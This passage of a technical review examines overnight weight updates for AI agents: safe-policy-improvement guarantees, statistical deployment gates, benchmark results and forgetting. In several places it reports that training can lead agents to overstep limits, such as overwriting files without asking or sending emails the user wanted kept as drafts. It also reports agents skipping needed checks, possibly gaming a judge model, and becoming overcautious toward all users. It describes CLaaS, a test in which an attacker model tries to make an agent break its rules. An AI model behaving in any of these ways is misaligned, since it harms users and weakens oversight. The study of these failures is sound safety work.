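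In practice, F only roughly approximates H. Zhai and Wang's adapter has about 40 million weights, so its H would have 1.6 quadrillion entries. F keeps one number per weight and ignores how weights act together. Yu and colleagues prove that a stronger penalty limits the damage, provided the penalty is large in every direction in which old tasks are sensitive. If the sample of old tasks includes no file overwrites, F may be near zero for the weights that make the agent ask before overwriting a file, in which case the penalty won't protect that habit. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the benefit was small.

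The assumption that the weights start at a minimum of the old-task loss is also fragile. It may be roughly true of a newly released model, although developers train for many goals at once and don't tune the model to one user's tasks. The first update generally makes it false. After one step, the gradient of the old-task loss is −ηHg instead of zero, so the first-order term returns. Repeating the step now raises the old-task loss three times as much as the first step did, while a step in the opposite direction would undo the first increase. Yu and colleagues assume at every stage that the weights minimise the average loss on all earlier tasks, but the ordinary training they analyse minimises only the loss on the latest ones.

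### Thirty nights of small steps

If the curvature stays fixed and the first night starts at a minimum, the damage from n equal steps in one direction is

$$\frac{1}{2}(n\eta g)^{\top}H(n\eta g)=n^2\cdot\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g^{\top}Hg$$

Thirty nights therefore cost 900 times as much as one. The step that cost 0.00005 adds up to 0.045.

Suppose instead that each night's step δ points in an independent random direction and averages zero. The expected damage is

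$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\left[\delta_i^{\top}H\delta_j\right]=n\cdot\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\delta^{\top}H\delta\right]$$

because the terms that pair different nights average out to zero. Thirty nights then cost about 30 times as much as one, or 0.0015 in the example.

Real updates probably combine random noise with a steady push in one direction. Small batches add the noise, while repetitive work, or a reward model that scores replies without a question slightly higher, pushes the weights the same way every night. Even a weak push soon does more damage than the noise. If the push accounts for a tenth of one night's damage, then after thirty nights it contributes 90 times one night's total damage, compared with 27 times for the noise.

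The 900-fold figure assumes that the push from training continues indefinitely. With GRPO, the push stops once the agent always writes the date correctly, because there is nothing left to reinforce. But a reward model that always scores longer replies higher would keep pushing.

A test that compares each model with the one before it can also miss steady growth. In the example, the thirtieth night adds 59 times as much damage as the first, but that is still only 0.003. An operator who accepts any nightly rise of up to 0.01 would accept all thirty updates, for a total rise of 0.045. If the operator applied the same limit to the total rise since the released model, they would reject the update on the fifteenth night.

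### Guarantees from safe policy improvement

Researchers on safe policy improvement want a stronger result, namely that an update won't lower the average reward, or will do so only with a small stated probability. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, get it by mixing the old policy with a candidate:

$$\pi_{new}=(1-\alpha)\,\pi+\alpha\,\pi'$$

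At each decision, the agent follows the candidate π′ with probability α and the old policy otherwise. The candidate may choose better actions on average in the situations the old policy reaches, but its own actions lead to other situations, where it may choose badly. A small α keeps those situations rare.

Let A be the candidate policy's average advantage over the old policy, R the largest possible reward, and γ the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. Kakade and Langford prove that if the agent follows the candidate in a fraction α = (1 − γ)A/(4R) of its decisions and the old policy in the rest, performance improves by at least A²/(8R). With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and A = 0.1, the agent follows the candidate in one decision out of 400, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

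The system also has to estimate A. Kakade and Langford assume that it can do this by restarting the agent in situations drawn from a chosen distribution. They call this "a much stronger assumption" than learning from experience that nobody can undo, which is the only kind a personal assistant has while in use. By their formula, estimating A to within 0.03 with 95% confidence takes about 33,000 restarts when there are two possible actions. The number grows with the square of the number of actions, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. The guarantee also doesn't carry over to weights, because scaling an adapter down to 1/400 of its size isn't the same as following it in one decision out of 400.

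Later work has similar difficulties outside small problems. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) explains that a classic method improves at every step when a table can list every situation, but may not when a neural network has to estimate the values, because the estimates contain errors. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) gives a guarantee with an error term that depends on how often each action appears in the data. For a problem with 100 situations, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, keeping that term below a tenth of the maximum return takes about 25 million records of each action in each situation where the policy may change. Some proofs have also turned out to be wrong. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) shows that one family of algorithms isn't provably safe, although its inventors and two later papers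 had said it was.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) bases its guarantee on a final test instead of the training step. The operator sets a minimum performance and an acceptable error probability δ. The algorithm uses a fifth of the records to pick one candidate policy and the rest to calculate a lower confidence bound on that candidate's performance. If the bound reaches the minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the old policy stays in place. The probability of returning a policy that performs below the minimum is at most δ.

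Thomas and colleagues found that their algorithm needed far less data than Kakade and Langford's method, which couldn't make a single change to a policy for a 4 by 4 grid within the number of attempts they plotted. On Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock its way up a hill, the strictest version of their algorithm improved the policy with 900 attempts. Versions with looser statistical assumptions needed as few as 50. With a 5% error rate allowed, the algorithm wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time.

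Testing a candidate update on records from older policies is difficult for an agent at work, because the algorithm weights each attempt by the product of the probability ratios at every step. Over a reply of 1,000 tokens, a ratio of 1.01 at each token multiplies to about 21,000, and a ratio of 0.99 multiplies to about 0.00004. A few attempts would then largely determine the estimate. Running the candidate on new simulated tasks avoids the reweighting, but the results are useful only if the simulation resembles the user's work.

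The guarantee also assumes that the process generating the tasks stays the same. Xia and colleagues update their agent because that process changes. Thomas and colleagues point out that companies retrain their advertising policies daily for the same reason, and that the guarantee is only approximate when the process changes.

The chance of error also adds up over repeated updates. Thomas and colleagues originally put the chance of approving at least one bad policy in k rounds at no more than 2δ, where δ is the limit on the chance of error in a single round. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ. If δ is 5% and the agent updates every night, the bound reaches 100% on the twentieth night and no longer guarantees anything.

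Chittepu and colleagues applied the same kind of test to language models with up to 3 billion weights. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. They then trained the assistant to be helpful under a deliberately pessimistic limit on harm, scored its replies to prompts they had set aside, and accepted it only if an upper confidence bound on the average harm was low enough. None of the thirty runs with a permitted failure rate of 10% produced an unsafe model by this measure. The guarantee covers the average of a learned harm score, so many harmless replies can offset a few very harmful ones. It also assumes that users' prompts don't change.

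### How much a gate can rule out

A gate is a set of tests that new weights must pass before they are deployed. A simple gate gives the agent n independent requests that should make it ask before overwriting a file, and rejects the weights if the agent ever fails to ask. An agent with a true failure rate of p passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, that is about 4.9%. After 300 trials without a failure, the operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

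| Trials, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Chance that an agent failing 1% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Practically zero |

Chittepu and colleagues' thirty clean runs fall in the first row, so they only just support the 10% limit. A test conversation in Fallah and colleagues' system takes 30 to 60 seconds, so 300 trials in a row would take two and a half to five hours. They could run overnight after a 90-minute update.

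A failure rate of 1% may still be too high, since an assistant that handles twenty overwrites a day would skip the question about once every five days. Requiring a perfect score also rejects some good updates. An agent that fails once in a thousand trials has a 26% chance of failing a gate of 300 trials. Allowing one failure would let more good updates through, but the operator would then need about 470 trials to support the same 1% limit.

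Small error rates matter more when the gate runs every night. Suppose 10% of nightly candidates are harmful and 5% of those pass. In a year, about 36 candidates would be harmful and about two of them would enter service. The chance that at least one does is 84%. More trials would help a lot if they were independent. With 890 trials a night, an agent that fails 1% of the time would pass about once in 7,700 attempts, and a harmful update of that kind would enter service less than once a century.

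Independent trials are hard to get. Ten rewordings of each of 30 requests make 300 trials, but if the agent's behaviour depends mainly on the underlying request, they provide little more information than 30 trials. Reusing a test set every night causes a similar problem. A harmful model that passed on Monday has a 95% chance of failing on Tuesday if its fault remains and the requests are new, but it will probably pass again if they are the same 300 requests.

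Reusing test data also lets the result of one test influence the next candidate. In one version of Thomas and colleagues' algorithm, the first test determines which policy collects the next records. Those records shape the next candidate, which is then tested partly on the old test data. Thomas and colleagues compare this to choosing a hypothesis from some data and then testing it on the same data. They kept this version because they expected the bias to be small and the benefit of a larger test set to outweigh it. The danger would be greater in MetaClaw if its gate trials went through the same proxy, because MetaClaw turns failed attempts into notes and the agent would soon have notes on the test itself.

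Trying several candidates on one test has the same effect. If each of seven harmful checkpoints had an independent 5% chance of passing, there would be a 30% chance that at least one passed. Checkpoints from a single night resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower. Prinster and colleagues warn against choosing the most aggressive policy that still looks safe, because this favours policies whose risk the data happen to understate. Their method starts from the safe policy, moves towards the optimised one, and stops before the first setting that exceeds the tolerance. A nightly system could similarly test its checkpoints in order and stop at the first failure, but it would still need new test requests.

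### Choosing which harms to test for

All of these guarantees depend on what someone chose to measure. If overnight training with no user present rewards an agent for no longer asking questions, the new policy would pass Thomas and colleagues' test with high confidence, and the result would be statistically correct because the reward did increase.

An operator can't test for every harm, and each one added to the gate requires more trials. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rates for twenty different harms are all below 1%, an operator needs about 600 clean trials for each, or 12,000 in total. At 30 to 60 seconds each, these would take 100 to 200 hours if run one at a time, so finishing overnight would mean running dozens at once. This calculation assumes the operator already has a list of harms to test. A list based on past incidents will omit any habit that no update has yet been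 seen to change, and 12,000 clean trials on other harms put no limit on how often the agent fails there.

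## Simulated deployments: does the agent improve?

Four studies have run an agent through a stream of simulated tasks and measured whether it improved as it learned. In each, at least one kind of weight training improved the agent. Only one study tested weight training and keeping records of past tasks in the prompt both separately and together, and it found that the records helped much more than the training.

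Xia and colleagues tested MetaClaw on 44 simulated days of office work. Liu and colleagues tested Sleep-Time Training on STT-Bench, which follows one fictional user for four days. Fallah and colleagues tested CLaaS on 100 scenarios in which an attacker tries to make the agent break its rules. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, Apple and UC San Diego, 2026) compared an unchanged model with 14 ways of learning on 109 tasks. The table gives each study's best score of each kind, in per cent. Each study used its own tasks and scoring, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

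| Study | Unchanged model | Text only | Weights only | Text and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues (Part I, Kimi-K2.5) | 21.4 | 28.3 | Not tested | 40.6 |
| Liu and colleagues (4 billion weights) | Not reported | 20.9 | 40.8 | Not tested |
| Fallah and colleagues | 27.2 | 24.1 | 75.2 | Not tested |
| Mirtaheri and colleagues | 28.8 | 49.4 | 37.0 | 51.6 |

### Adding training to text

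MetaClaw's benchmark has 934 questions. Some are multiple-choice questions about procedure. In the others, the agent creates or edits a file and a program checks it. Part I lasts 30 days and gets steadily harder. Part II lasts 14 days and introduces five rules that are missing from the agent's instructions, starting with ISO 8601 times on day 1 and ending with a completion log on day 10. The agent has to learn these rules from feedback on its mistakes. In the published example, that feedback includes the full rule, so the skill writer has little to infer.

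On Part I, notes raised Kimi-K2.5's average score from 21.4% to 28.3%, but the share of file tasks it got completely right stayed at 2.0%. Weight training raised the average to 40.6% and that share to 16.5%. GPT-5.2 averaged 41.1% without notes or training. Notes helped more on Part II, where success depends mainly on following the hidden rules. There, the share of file tasks Kimi-K2.5 got completely right rose from 18.2% to 33.8% with notes, and to 51.9% with training as well.

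After weight training, Kimi-K2.5's multiple-choice accuracy on Part I fell slightly, so all of the extra improvement came from the file tasks. Xia and colleagues think training shifted the policy towards file work, which would make the drop a mild case of forgetting.

The starting scores are puzzlingly low. Under the published scoring rule, ticking multiple-choice options at random would earn about 50% on average. Yet Kimi-K2.5 would have averaged only 29% on the multiple-choice questions in Part II even if all its points on that part came from them. Perhaps only perfect answers counted, or perhaps the checker couldn't parse many of its answers, in which case some of the later improvement may just be better formatting.

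On Part II, the trained agent got about 9% of the files right on days 1 to 4 and every file right on days 12 and 14. Xia and colleagues credit weight training for the improvement after day 8, but they don't say on which days the weights changed, and the agent was also collecting notes throughout. On the last days of Part I, every version of the agent did similarly badly.

MetaClaw's experiments also didn't include training without notes, so they can't show whether training needs the notes. Mirtaheri and colleagues did test training alone, with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. They assembled four sets of tasks, each in one environment: 22 repairs to a code library, 21 tasks in a group of simulated apps, 22 measurements in a simulated laboratory and 44 faulty database queries. The agent made 16 scored attempts at each new task, learned from them, then practised the same task again, unscored, before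 moving on. The score therefore measures how much experience with earlier tasks helps with a new one.

GRPO alone raised the average success rate from 28.8% to 37.0%, and memory alone raised it to 49.4%. This memory was cruder than MetaClaw's notes, since it replayed up to about 76,000 tokens of past attempts in the prompt. The best version kept only successful attempts and stopped adding new ones when the space ran out. Combining it with GRPO raised the success rate to 51.6%.

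Training therefore added only about 2 points to the best memory. Mirtaheri and colleagues ran the tasks in five different orders, and the change ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 6.7, so the average gain could be due to chance. Training helped most with the memory rule that did worst on its own, adding 6.3 points and improving results in all 20 combinations of environment and task order.

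In MetaClaw, adding training to notes raised the score by 12 points. Part of this gain may be due to the notes supplying only rules. The record of a successful attempt also includes every step of carrying out the rule, and Kimi-K2.5 had difficulty carrying out file tasks. With full records in its prompt, it might have needed less training, but it would have had to process tens of thousands of extra tokens for every task.

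Training may also catch up with memory over a longer period. On the database tasks, the longest of the four sets, GRPO alone did about as well as the best memory method alone (33.1% against 32.7%).

### Shortcuts learned from old records

Mirtaheri and colleagues also examined what the agents did during each attempt. With old records in its prompt, the agent spent less time rediscovering how its environment worked. It read less documentation in the app tasks and searched the code library less. But it also skipped checks that the new task needed. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted a fix without testing it with a query. Adding GRPO restored most of the testing, and the agent still avoided needless searches.

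In one app task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people and request the money from three roommates. In a sample attempt with memory alone, it asked each roommate for $31.25 and finished. In one with memory and GRPO, it asked for the correct $29.75 and read the requests back before finishing. All 16 attempts with GRPO passed, compared with 10 of 16 with memory alone. Only seven of the 16 GRPO attempts included a final check, so the checks can't explain the whole improvement.

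A plausible reason for the difference is that GRPO reinforces whatever earns a reward on the current task. If copying an old procedure without checking it leads to failures, training makes the agent less likely to do so. Mirtaheri and colleagues found their records consistent with this explanation, but they didn't test it, for example by forcing an agent to check or preventing it from checking.

An adapter trained alongside old records can also come to depend on them. After one set of runs, Mirtaheri and colleagues removed the records and tested the trained weights alone on tasks the agent had already seen. The weights alone still beat the original model in three of the environments, but did worse than it in the app environment. A user who deletes an agent's stored records to restore the released agent could therefore end up with a worse one unless the system also removes the adapter.

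### Training on a stronger model's corrections

STT-Bench has 20 families of tasks for training and another 20 for testing only. Each training family has a different version for each of the four days. The agent trains on the first three versions and is tested on the fourth. All the tasks belong to one fictional start-up founder with fixed preferences, such as having email replies left as drafts.

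The score multiplies three fractions: how much of the task the agent completed, how efficiently it worked and how well it followed the user's preferences. An agent that does 90% of the job, takes twice as many steps as the reference solution and follows two of three preferences scores 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.67, or about 30%. Because the fractions are multiplied, moderate improvements in each can produce a large improvement in the score. The model with 4 billion weights scored 40.8 with Sleep-Time Training, against 21.8 with the best rival method. If the three fractions were equal, each would be about 0.74 with Sleep-Time Training and 0.60 with the rival method.

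The improvement carried over to new work. The trained model scored 40.3 on the fourth day's versions of familiar tasks, compared with 23.5 for the best rival, and 26.4 on new task families, compared with 12.8. It also seems to have learned the user's preferences, since its overall score fell only from 40.8 to 39.3 when the prompts stopped mentioning them. Under the same change, the score of one rival, ReasoningBank, rose from 20.9 to 23.5. Less information shouldn't help, so differences of two or three points may well be noise.

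The lead over the best rival shrank to 9.4 points with a model of 9 billion weights and was 7.0 points with an older model of 30 billion weights. Liu and colleagues report no scores for the unchanged models, so their results don't show how much each model improved.

The comparison with text memory is also unequal. In Sleep-Time Training, the outside model GPT-5.6-Luna corrects the agent's attempts, but the rival systems used it only to write and manage memories or to score steps. ReasoningBank learned from 20 attempts a day and placed one retrieved entry in the prompt, while Sleep-Time Training used 240 attempts plus the corrections. A fairer test would give the memory system the corrected attempts as text. Results from Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that complete successful examples could help it a lot.

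More practice without corrections doesn't seem to be enough. OpenClaw-RL, the competing method that scored 21.8, also trained the weights, with 320 attempts a day. Liu and colleagues tested the two stages of their method separately. Imitating corrected attempts scored 24.3, and reinforcement learning with repaired steps scored 23.7. Together they scored 40.8, probably because imitation helps the agent succeed on some of its own attempts, which reinforcement learning can then reinforce.

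GPT-5.6-Luna also judges 672 of the benchmark's 1,021 checks, and fixed rules decide the other 349. An agent trained on one model's corrections might score well partly because it has learned to produce outputs that model rates highly. Scoring the agent with a different model or human judges could show whether this happened.

### How self-distillation works

Self-distillation assigns credit to each token separately, by comparing the model's probabilities with and without feedback in its context, whereas GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduced SDPO, the version of self-distillation used in both CLaaS and the Apple study.

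The agent first makes an attempt y at a request x. The trainer then adds feedback f to the prompt. This can be an error message, a comment or a successful attempt at the same task. With the feedback in view, a copy of the model goes through the original attempt and recalculates the probability of each possible token at each position. It doesn't write a new answer. The advantage of a token ŷ at position t is

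$$\hat{A}_t(\hat{y}) = \log\frac{\pi(\hat{y}\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi(\hat{y}\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where y with the subscript <t stands for the part of the attempt before that position. Training raises the probability of tokens that became more likely with the feedback and lowers the probability of those that became less likely. The aim is for the agent to behave without the feedback as it would have behaved with it.

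Suppose the assistant is about to write a time in the release log, and it gives "April" a probability of 0.9 and "2026" 0.05. When feedback that times must be in ISO 8601 format is added to the prompt, the probabilities become 0.1 and 0.8. The advantage is log(0.1/0.9), or −2.2, for "April" and log(0.8/0.05), or 2.8, for "2026". Tokens unrelated to the date get an advantage near zero. Unlike GRPO, this method can teach the agent something even when every attempt fails.

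The method works only if the model can use the feedback well. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size. On programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% against GRPO's 41.2%, and it matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. The results were closer on tool use, which is more like an assistant's work. After five hours of training, SDPO scored 68.5% to GRPO's 67.7% with one model, and 62.1% to GRPO's 65.0% with another.

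SDPO did far better than the alternatives in CLaaS. Each scenario gives the agent several rules, and another model then has up to three messages to make the agent break one, adjusting its approach after each failure. Before training, Qwen3-8B kept its rules in 54.3% of scenarios when the attacker had one message and in 27.2% when it had three. Fallah and colleagues trained it on five groups of 20 scenarios in turn. Afterward, it kept its rules in 75.2% of all scenarios with SDPO, 49.0% with PPO and 43.9% with REINFORCE++. With no training, but with past attacks and feedback in the prompt, it kept its rules in 24.1%.

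The final figures include scenarios the agent had trained on. On groups of scenarios it hadn't yet trained on, SDPO averaged 61.2%, compared with 28.3% for putting examples in the prompt, so most of the skill carried over to new attacks.

Reusing old examples accounts for much of SDPO's lead. When Fallah and colleagues discarded examples after one update, SDPO reached 45.3% and REINFORCE++ reached 31.2%. When they kept examples for up to 5, 25 and 50 updates, SDPO reached 52.1%, 68.4% and 75.2%. REINFORCE++ was 24.5 points behind SDPO at the limit of 25, and its training collapsed at 50.

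Fallah and colleagues also report less forgetting with SDPO (4.2 points) than with a frozen model given examples in its prompt (8.9 points), but both numbers could be entirely noise. For each group of scenarios, they subtract the final score from the best score at any checkpoint since the agent trained on that group. The result can never be negative, and random variation makes it positive even if the agent's ability doesn't change. If each test ran the 20 scenarios once, an agent with a constant 25% chance of success would appear to forget up to about 9 points.

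### Why self-distillation failed elsewhere

Mirtaheri and colleagues found that SDPO alone lowered average success from 28.8% to 27.1%. The drop came from the app tasks, where success fell from 57.7% to 44.8%. Success rose by more than 3 points on both the code and the laboratory tasks and barely changed on the database tasks. Adding SDPO to memory helped with two of the four memory rules and hurt with the other two.

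Training settings probably don't explain the contrast with CLaaS. Both studies trained rank-32 adapters with the same learning rate on Qwen models of similar size. Mirtaheri and colleagues took only three training steps per task with SDPO, without reusing old attempts, and eight with GRPO. SDPO had more practice attempts per task, 48 compared with 32 for GRPO. Fewer steps could explain a smaller improvement, but not a 13-point fall.

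The two studies gave the teacher copy of the model very different feedback. After a failure in CLaaS, the teacher receives feedback that the user's message was an attack and that the system's rules take priority, which is just as useful in the next scenario. In the Apple study, the teacher receives a successful attempt at the same task, if there is one. In the electricity bill task, that attempt would include the roommates' names and the amount owed. With these already in its prompt, the teacher has less need to look them up, and the agent may learn to act as if they were in its prompt too.

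Experiments in mathematics support this idea. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a model 100 problems, with and without the full solution in its prompt. Its answers averaged 182.5 words of doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe", without the solution and 8.8 with it. Training the model on 800 correct answers written with the solution in view lowered its accuracy on a set of competition problems from 54.8% to 20.2%. Training it instead on 800 correct answers written without the solution lowered accuracy only to 51.0%. Although correct, the answers written with the solution in view taught the model to skip the doubting and rechecking it needed when it had no solution to look at.

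SDPO had the same effect in Kim and colleagues' experiments, and in the worst case performance on that set dropped by about 40%. The drop was smaller when the teacher saw less of the solution. They also found that suppressing doubt can speed up learning on a narrow set of problems but hurts on varied or unfamiliar ones. This would fit SDPO's success in the CLaaS scenarios, which are all versions of one job, following the rules while under attack.

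Still, the explanation only partly fits the Apple results. On the database tasks, SDPO made the agent run fewer test queries, but its success rate hardly changed. On the app tasks, where success fell most, the agent looked up documentation about as often as before but submitted more wrong answers. It might have skipped other kinds of checking. Mirtaheri and colleagues treat the idea that SDPO reinforces shortcuts as a hypothesis.

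The two studies also had different results with text, and here the reason seems clearer. The memory in CLaaS held up to 20,000 tokens of attackers' messages and feedback on the results, but left out the agent's own replies, so it contained no example of a good defence to copy. Each scenario also had a new combination of rules. In the Apple study, the agent could copy complete successes, and tasks in the same environment shared facts such as how a database was organised. Text seems well suited to passing on facts like these, and weight training to building a habit that applies everywhere.

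### The case for leaving the weights alone

Some developers would rather keep an agent's weights fixed after release and have it learn only through text. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) argue that updating weights requires training infrastructure, risks forgetting, and needs "a fresh evaluation and safety cycle for every update". They think many organisations can't afford this. But ordinary work already produces feedback that an agent could turn into notes, for example when a customer accepts a solution or a colleague edits a draft. All three authors work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they tested.

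Their agents handled 97 banking tasks, each a conversation with a simulated customer, and could search about 700 policy documents. The agents went through the set four times and wrote a rule for their shared memory after each conversation. Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of conversations without this memory, 10.3% when it learned only whether it had been right, and 17.0% when it also saw the correct actions after each failure. With the same corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

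A memory can also move from one model to another. With rules written by Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large reached 28.9%, much better than with its own. Claude Sonnet 5 improved to 31.4% with rules from the weaker Mistral Large. An adapter fits only the model it was trained on, so an operator who switches models has to train a new adapter but can keep the notes. This is a strong practical argument for keeping memory as text, given how often developers replace their models.

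The experiment is weaker evidence about new tasks, because each agent met the same 97 tasks four times and learned the correct actions for those it failed. In the first round, when every task was new, the memory gathered lessons from other tasks, but this made little difference. Mistral Large solved nine tasks with memory and corrections, compared with six without them, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 compared with 22. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each banking task depends on its own rule. Text can help with unfamiliar tasks when the tasks have more in common, as in the Apple study.

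Written rules didn't guarantee that the agent would keep succeeding, either. When the models learned from corrections, Mistral Large repeated a success in the next round only 65% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 83% of the time. An agent may sometimes apply a rule to a situation that only looks like the one the rule was written for.

An agent whose weights stay fixed still needs safety tests. The agents in the Apple study skipped checks because of old records in their prompts, with no change to their weights. An operator who tests every weight update has reason to test new notes too. People can read notes and delete a bad one, which should make faults in notes easier to find and fix than faults in the weights.

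### Repeated attempts and instant feedback

A real assistant usually gets one attempt at a task. In the Apple study, the agent gets 16 attempts from the same starting point, then at least 16 more for practice. The extra attempts help both memory and GRPO. If an agent succeeds at a task 20% of the time, it has a 97% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, which the memory can store or GRPO can reinforce. Both methods would probably learn more slowly from a real user's tasks.

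CLaaS comes closer to real use, because it learns from scenarios as they arrive and doesn't need repeats. But a program checks every reply against the rules and gives feedback immediately. Real users may not notice a mistake for days, and may blame the agent for something it did correctly. Tablan and colleagues likewise gave their agents perfectly reliable feedback and left the study of feedback errors to other work.

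People also wrote or selected the tasks in advance, usually so that a computer could score them. Xia and colleagues warn that the size of their gains may not carry over to real work, and put more weight on the direction of the results. STT-Bench has only one user, whose preferences never change. An agent that permanently learns these preferences does well there, but it would need to unlearn old preferences if a real user changed their mind.

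None of the four studies compared idle-time updates with any other schedule. Mirtaheri and colleagues updated the weights after every round of attempts, Fallah and colleagues trained while the agent worked, and Liu and colleagues trained once a day. Their tasks and methods differ too much for a comparison across studies to show any effect of timing. Researchers could test this directly with the setup from the Apple study by giving two agents the same tasks, updating one after each task and the other after every ten, and measuring how much the delay reduces performance. They could also check whether less frequent updates do less damage to other abilities.

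### What the studies measured about safety

None of the four papers or their appendices reports a separate safety test, such as checking whether the trained agents still refused harmful requests or asked before taking risky actions. CLaaS comes closest, because its task requires the agent to follow the system's rules under attack. Its results show that weight updates can make an agent much better at one kind of safe behaviour if the training rewards it.

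That improvement may have a drawback the benchmark can't measure. Every user in CLaaS is an attacker, and the feedback after each failure includes that information. An agent that learned to distrust all users could score well and still be irritating to work with. Fallah and colleagues didn't test the trained model on ordinary requests.

STT-Bench measures some caution as part of its preference score. In one family of tasks, the user wants email replies left as drafts, and a rule checks that the agent doesn't send them. But this is one of three preferences, so an agent that sends the email loses at most a third of the score. On the third day, the training prompt is a request for a reply that doesn't mention leaving it as a draft. The model that scores training attempts isn't given the hidden preferences, so an agent that sends the email could still earn full reward.

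The agent's instructions for Part I of MetaClaw's benchmark include "Do NOT ask clarifying questions", so any training on these tasks rewards the agent for going ahead without asking. Xia and colleagues didn't test whether the trained agent would still ask before a risky action when it had the chance. MetaClaw also uses another model to shorten the agent's original instructions to under 2,000 tokens. The prompt for this step includes an order to keep all safety prohibitions, but they report no test of whether the shortened version keeps them.

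## Experiments on forgetting

Researchers measure forgetting by training a model on several tasks in turn and testing it on all of them after each update. Here is a made-up example, with scores in per cent:

| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After update 1, on task A | 70 | 40 | 55 |
| After update 2, on task B | 74 | 65 | 50 |
| After update 3, on task C | 62 | 60 | 80 |

Task A peaked at 74% and ended at 62%, a loss of 12 points. Task B lost 5 points and task C lost none, so the average loss on the two earlier tasks was 8.5 points. Yet the average score over all three tasks rose from 55% to 63% and then 67%, so an operator who watched only that average would miss the losses.

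A common alternative, backward transfer, starts from the score right after the model trained on each task instead of from its best score. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\mathrm{BWT}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i<N}\left(a_{i,N}-a_{i,i}\right)$$

Here $a_{i,j}$ is the score on task i after update j, and N is the number of tasks. In the example, backward transfer is (−8 − 5)/2, or −6.5, and the negative value indicates forgetting. Measuring from the best score gives a larger loss, partly because the best score may be high by chance. CLaaS's forgetting scores have the same problem. On a test of 100 questions, a score of 65% has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so task B's whole loss could be due to chance.

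Neither measure counts task C's fall from 55% to 50% during update 2, because the model hadn't yet trained on task C. They also miss losses in most of the abilities an assistant has at release, because no later update trains on those abilities. Researchers therefore also run general benchmarks before and after training. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) found that most of the losses were on tests where the model has to write something, such as code, a worked solution or a refusal, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly steady. An agent has to write out its actions, so multiple-choice tests would probably understate what it has lost.

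### Three medical subjects in turn

Yu and colleagues trained two small models on exam questions in anatomy, then biochemistry, then dentistry. In each subject, a model answered up to 1,000 questions with written reasoning, and the researchers trained a rank-16 adapter on the correct answers. They did this once with ordinary training and once with their penalty on changing important weights, which they estimated from 100 examples. These are the accuracies after all three subjects, in per cent:

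| Model and training | Anatomy | Biochemistry | Dentistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, no penalty | 29.4 | 37.2 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, penalty | 30.5 | 38.4 | 33.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B, no penalty | 68.9 | 79.4 | 53.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B, penalty | 70.3 | 79.5 | 53.5 |

With ordinary training, scores on earlier subjects fell during later training. Final scores were higher with the penalty in all six comparisons, by 0.85 points on average, but this is weak evidence that the penalty prevents forgetting. Yu and colleagues give no error bars for these scores. With 1,000 test questions, a score near 30% would have a standard error of 1.4 points, more than the 1.1-point gain in anatomy. The three scores for each model also come from the same final weights, so they aren't independent.

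The dentistry results are another reason to doubt that the penalty reduces forgetting. Dentistry was the last subject trained, so the models had no chance to forget it, and a penalty on changing weights should if anything have made it harder to learn. Yet dentistry scores were 0.8 and 0.5 points higher with the penalty, not much less than the average gain of 0.95 on the two earlier subjects. Either the penalty helps for some reason other than retention, or differences of this size are noise. Qwen3-0.6B also had little knowledge of anatomy to forget, given that guessing among four options would score 25%.

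Updating an agent's notes can also make it worse at older tasks. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues kept the weights fixed and let models update their notes on problem-solving strategies. After the models added notes on geometry, their accuracy on older kinds of mathematics problem fell from 83.9% to 81.6%. When the system protected notes that had repeatedly proved useful, accuracy fell only to 83.3%.

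### Why on-policy training may forget less

Yu and colleagues trained each model on its own correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, more often uses examples from people or another model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that training on such examples makes a model forget more than on-policy reinforcement learning does.

"RL's Razor: Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less" compares supervised fine-tuning with GRPO with no KL penalty. The researchers trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. Old abilities hardly changed as the models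 learned with GRPO, but declined substantially with supervised fine-tuning, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

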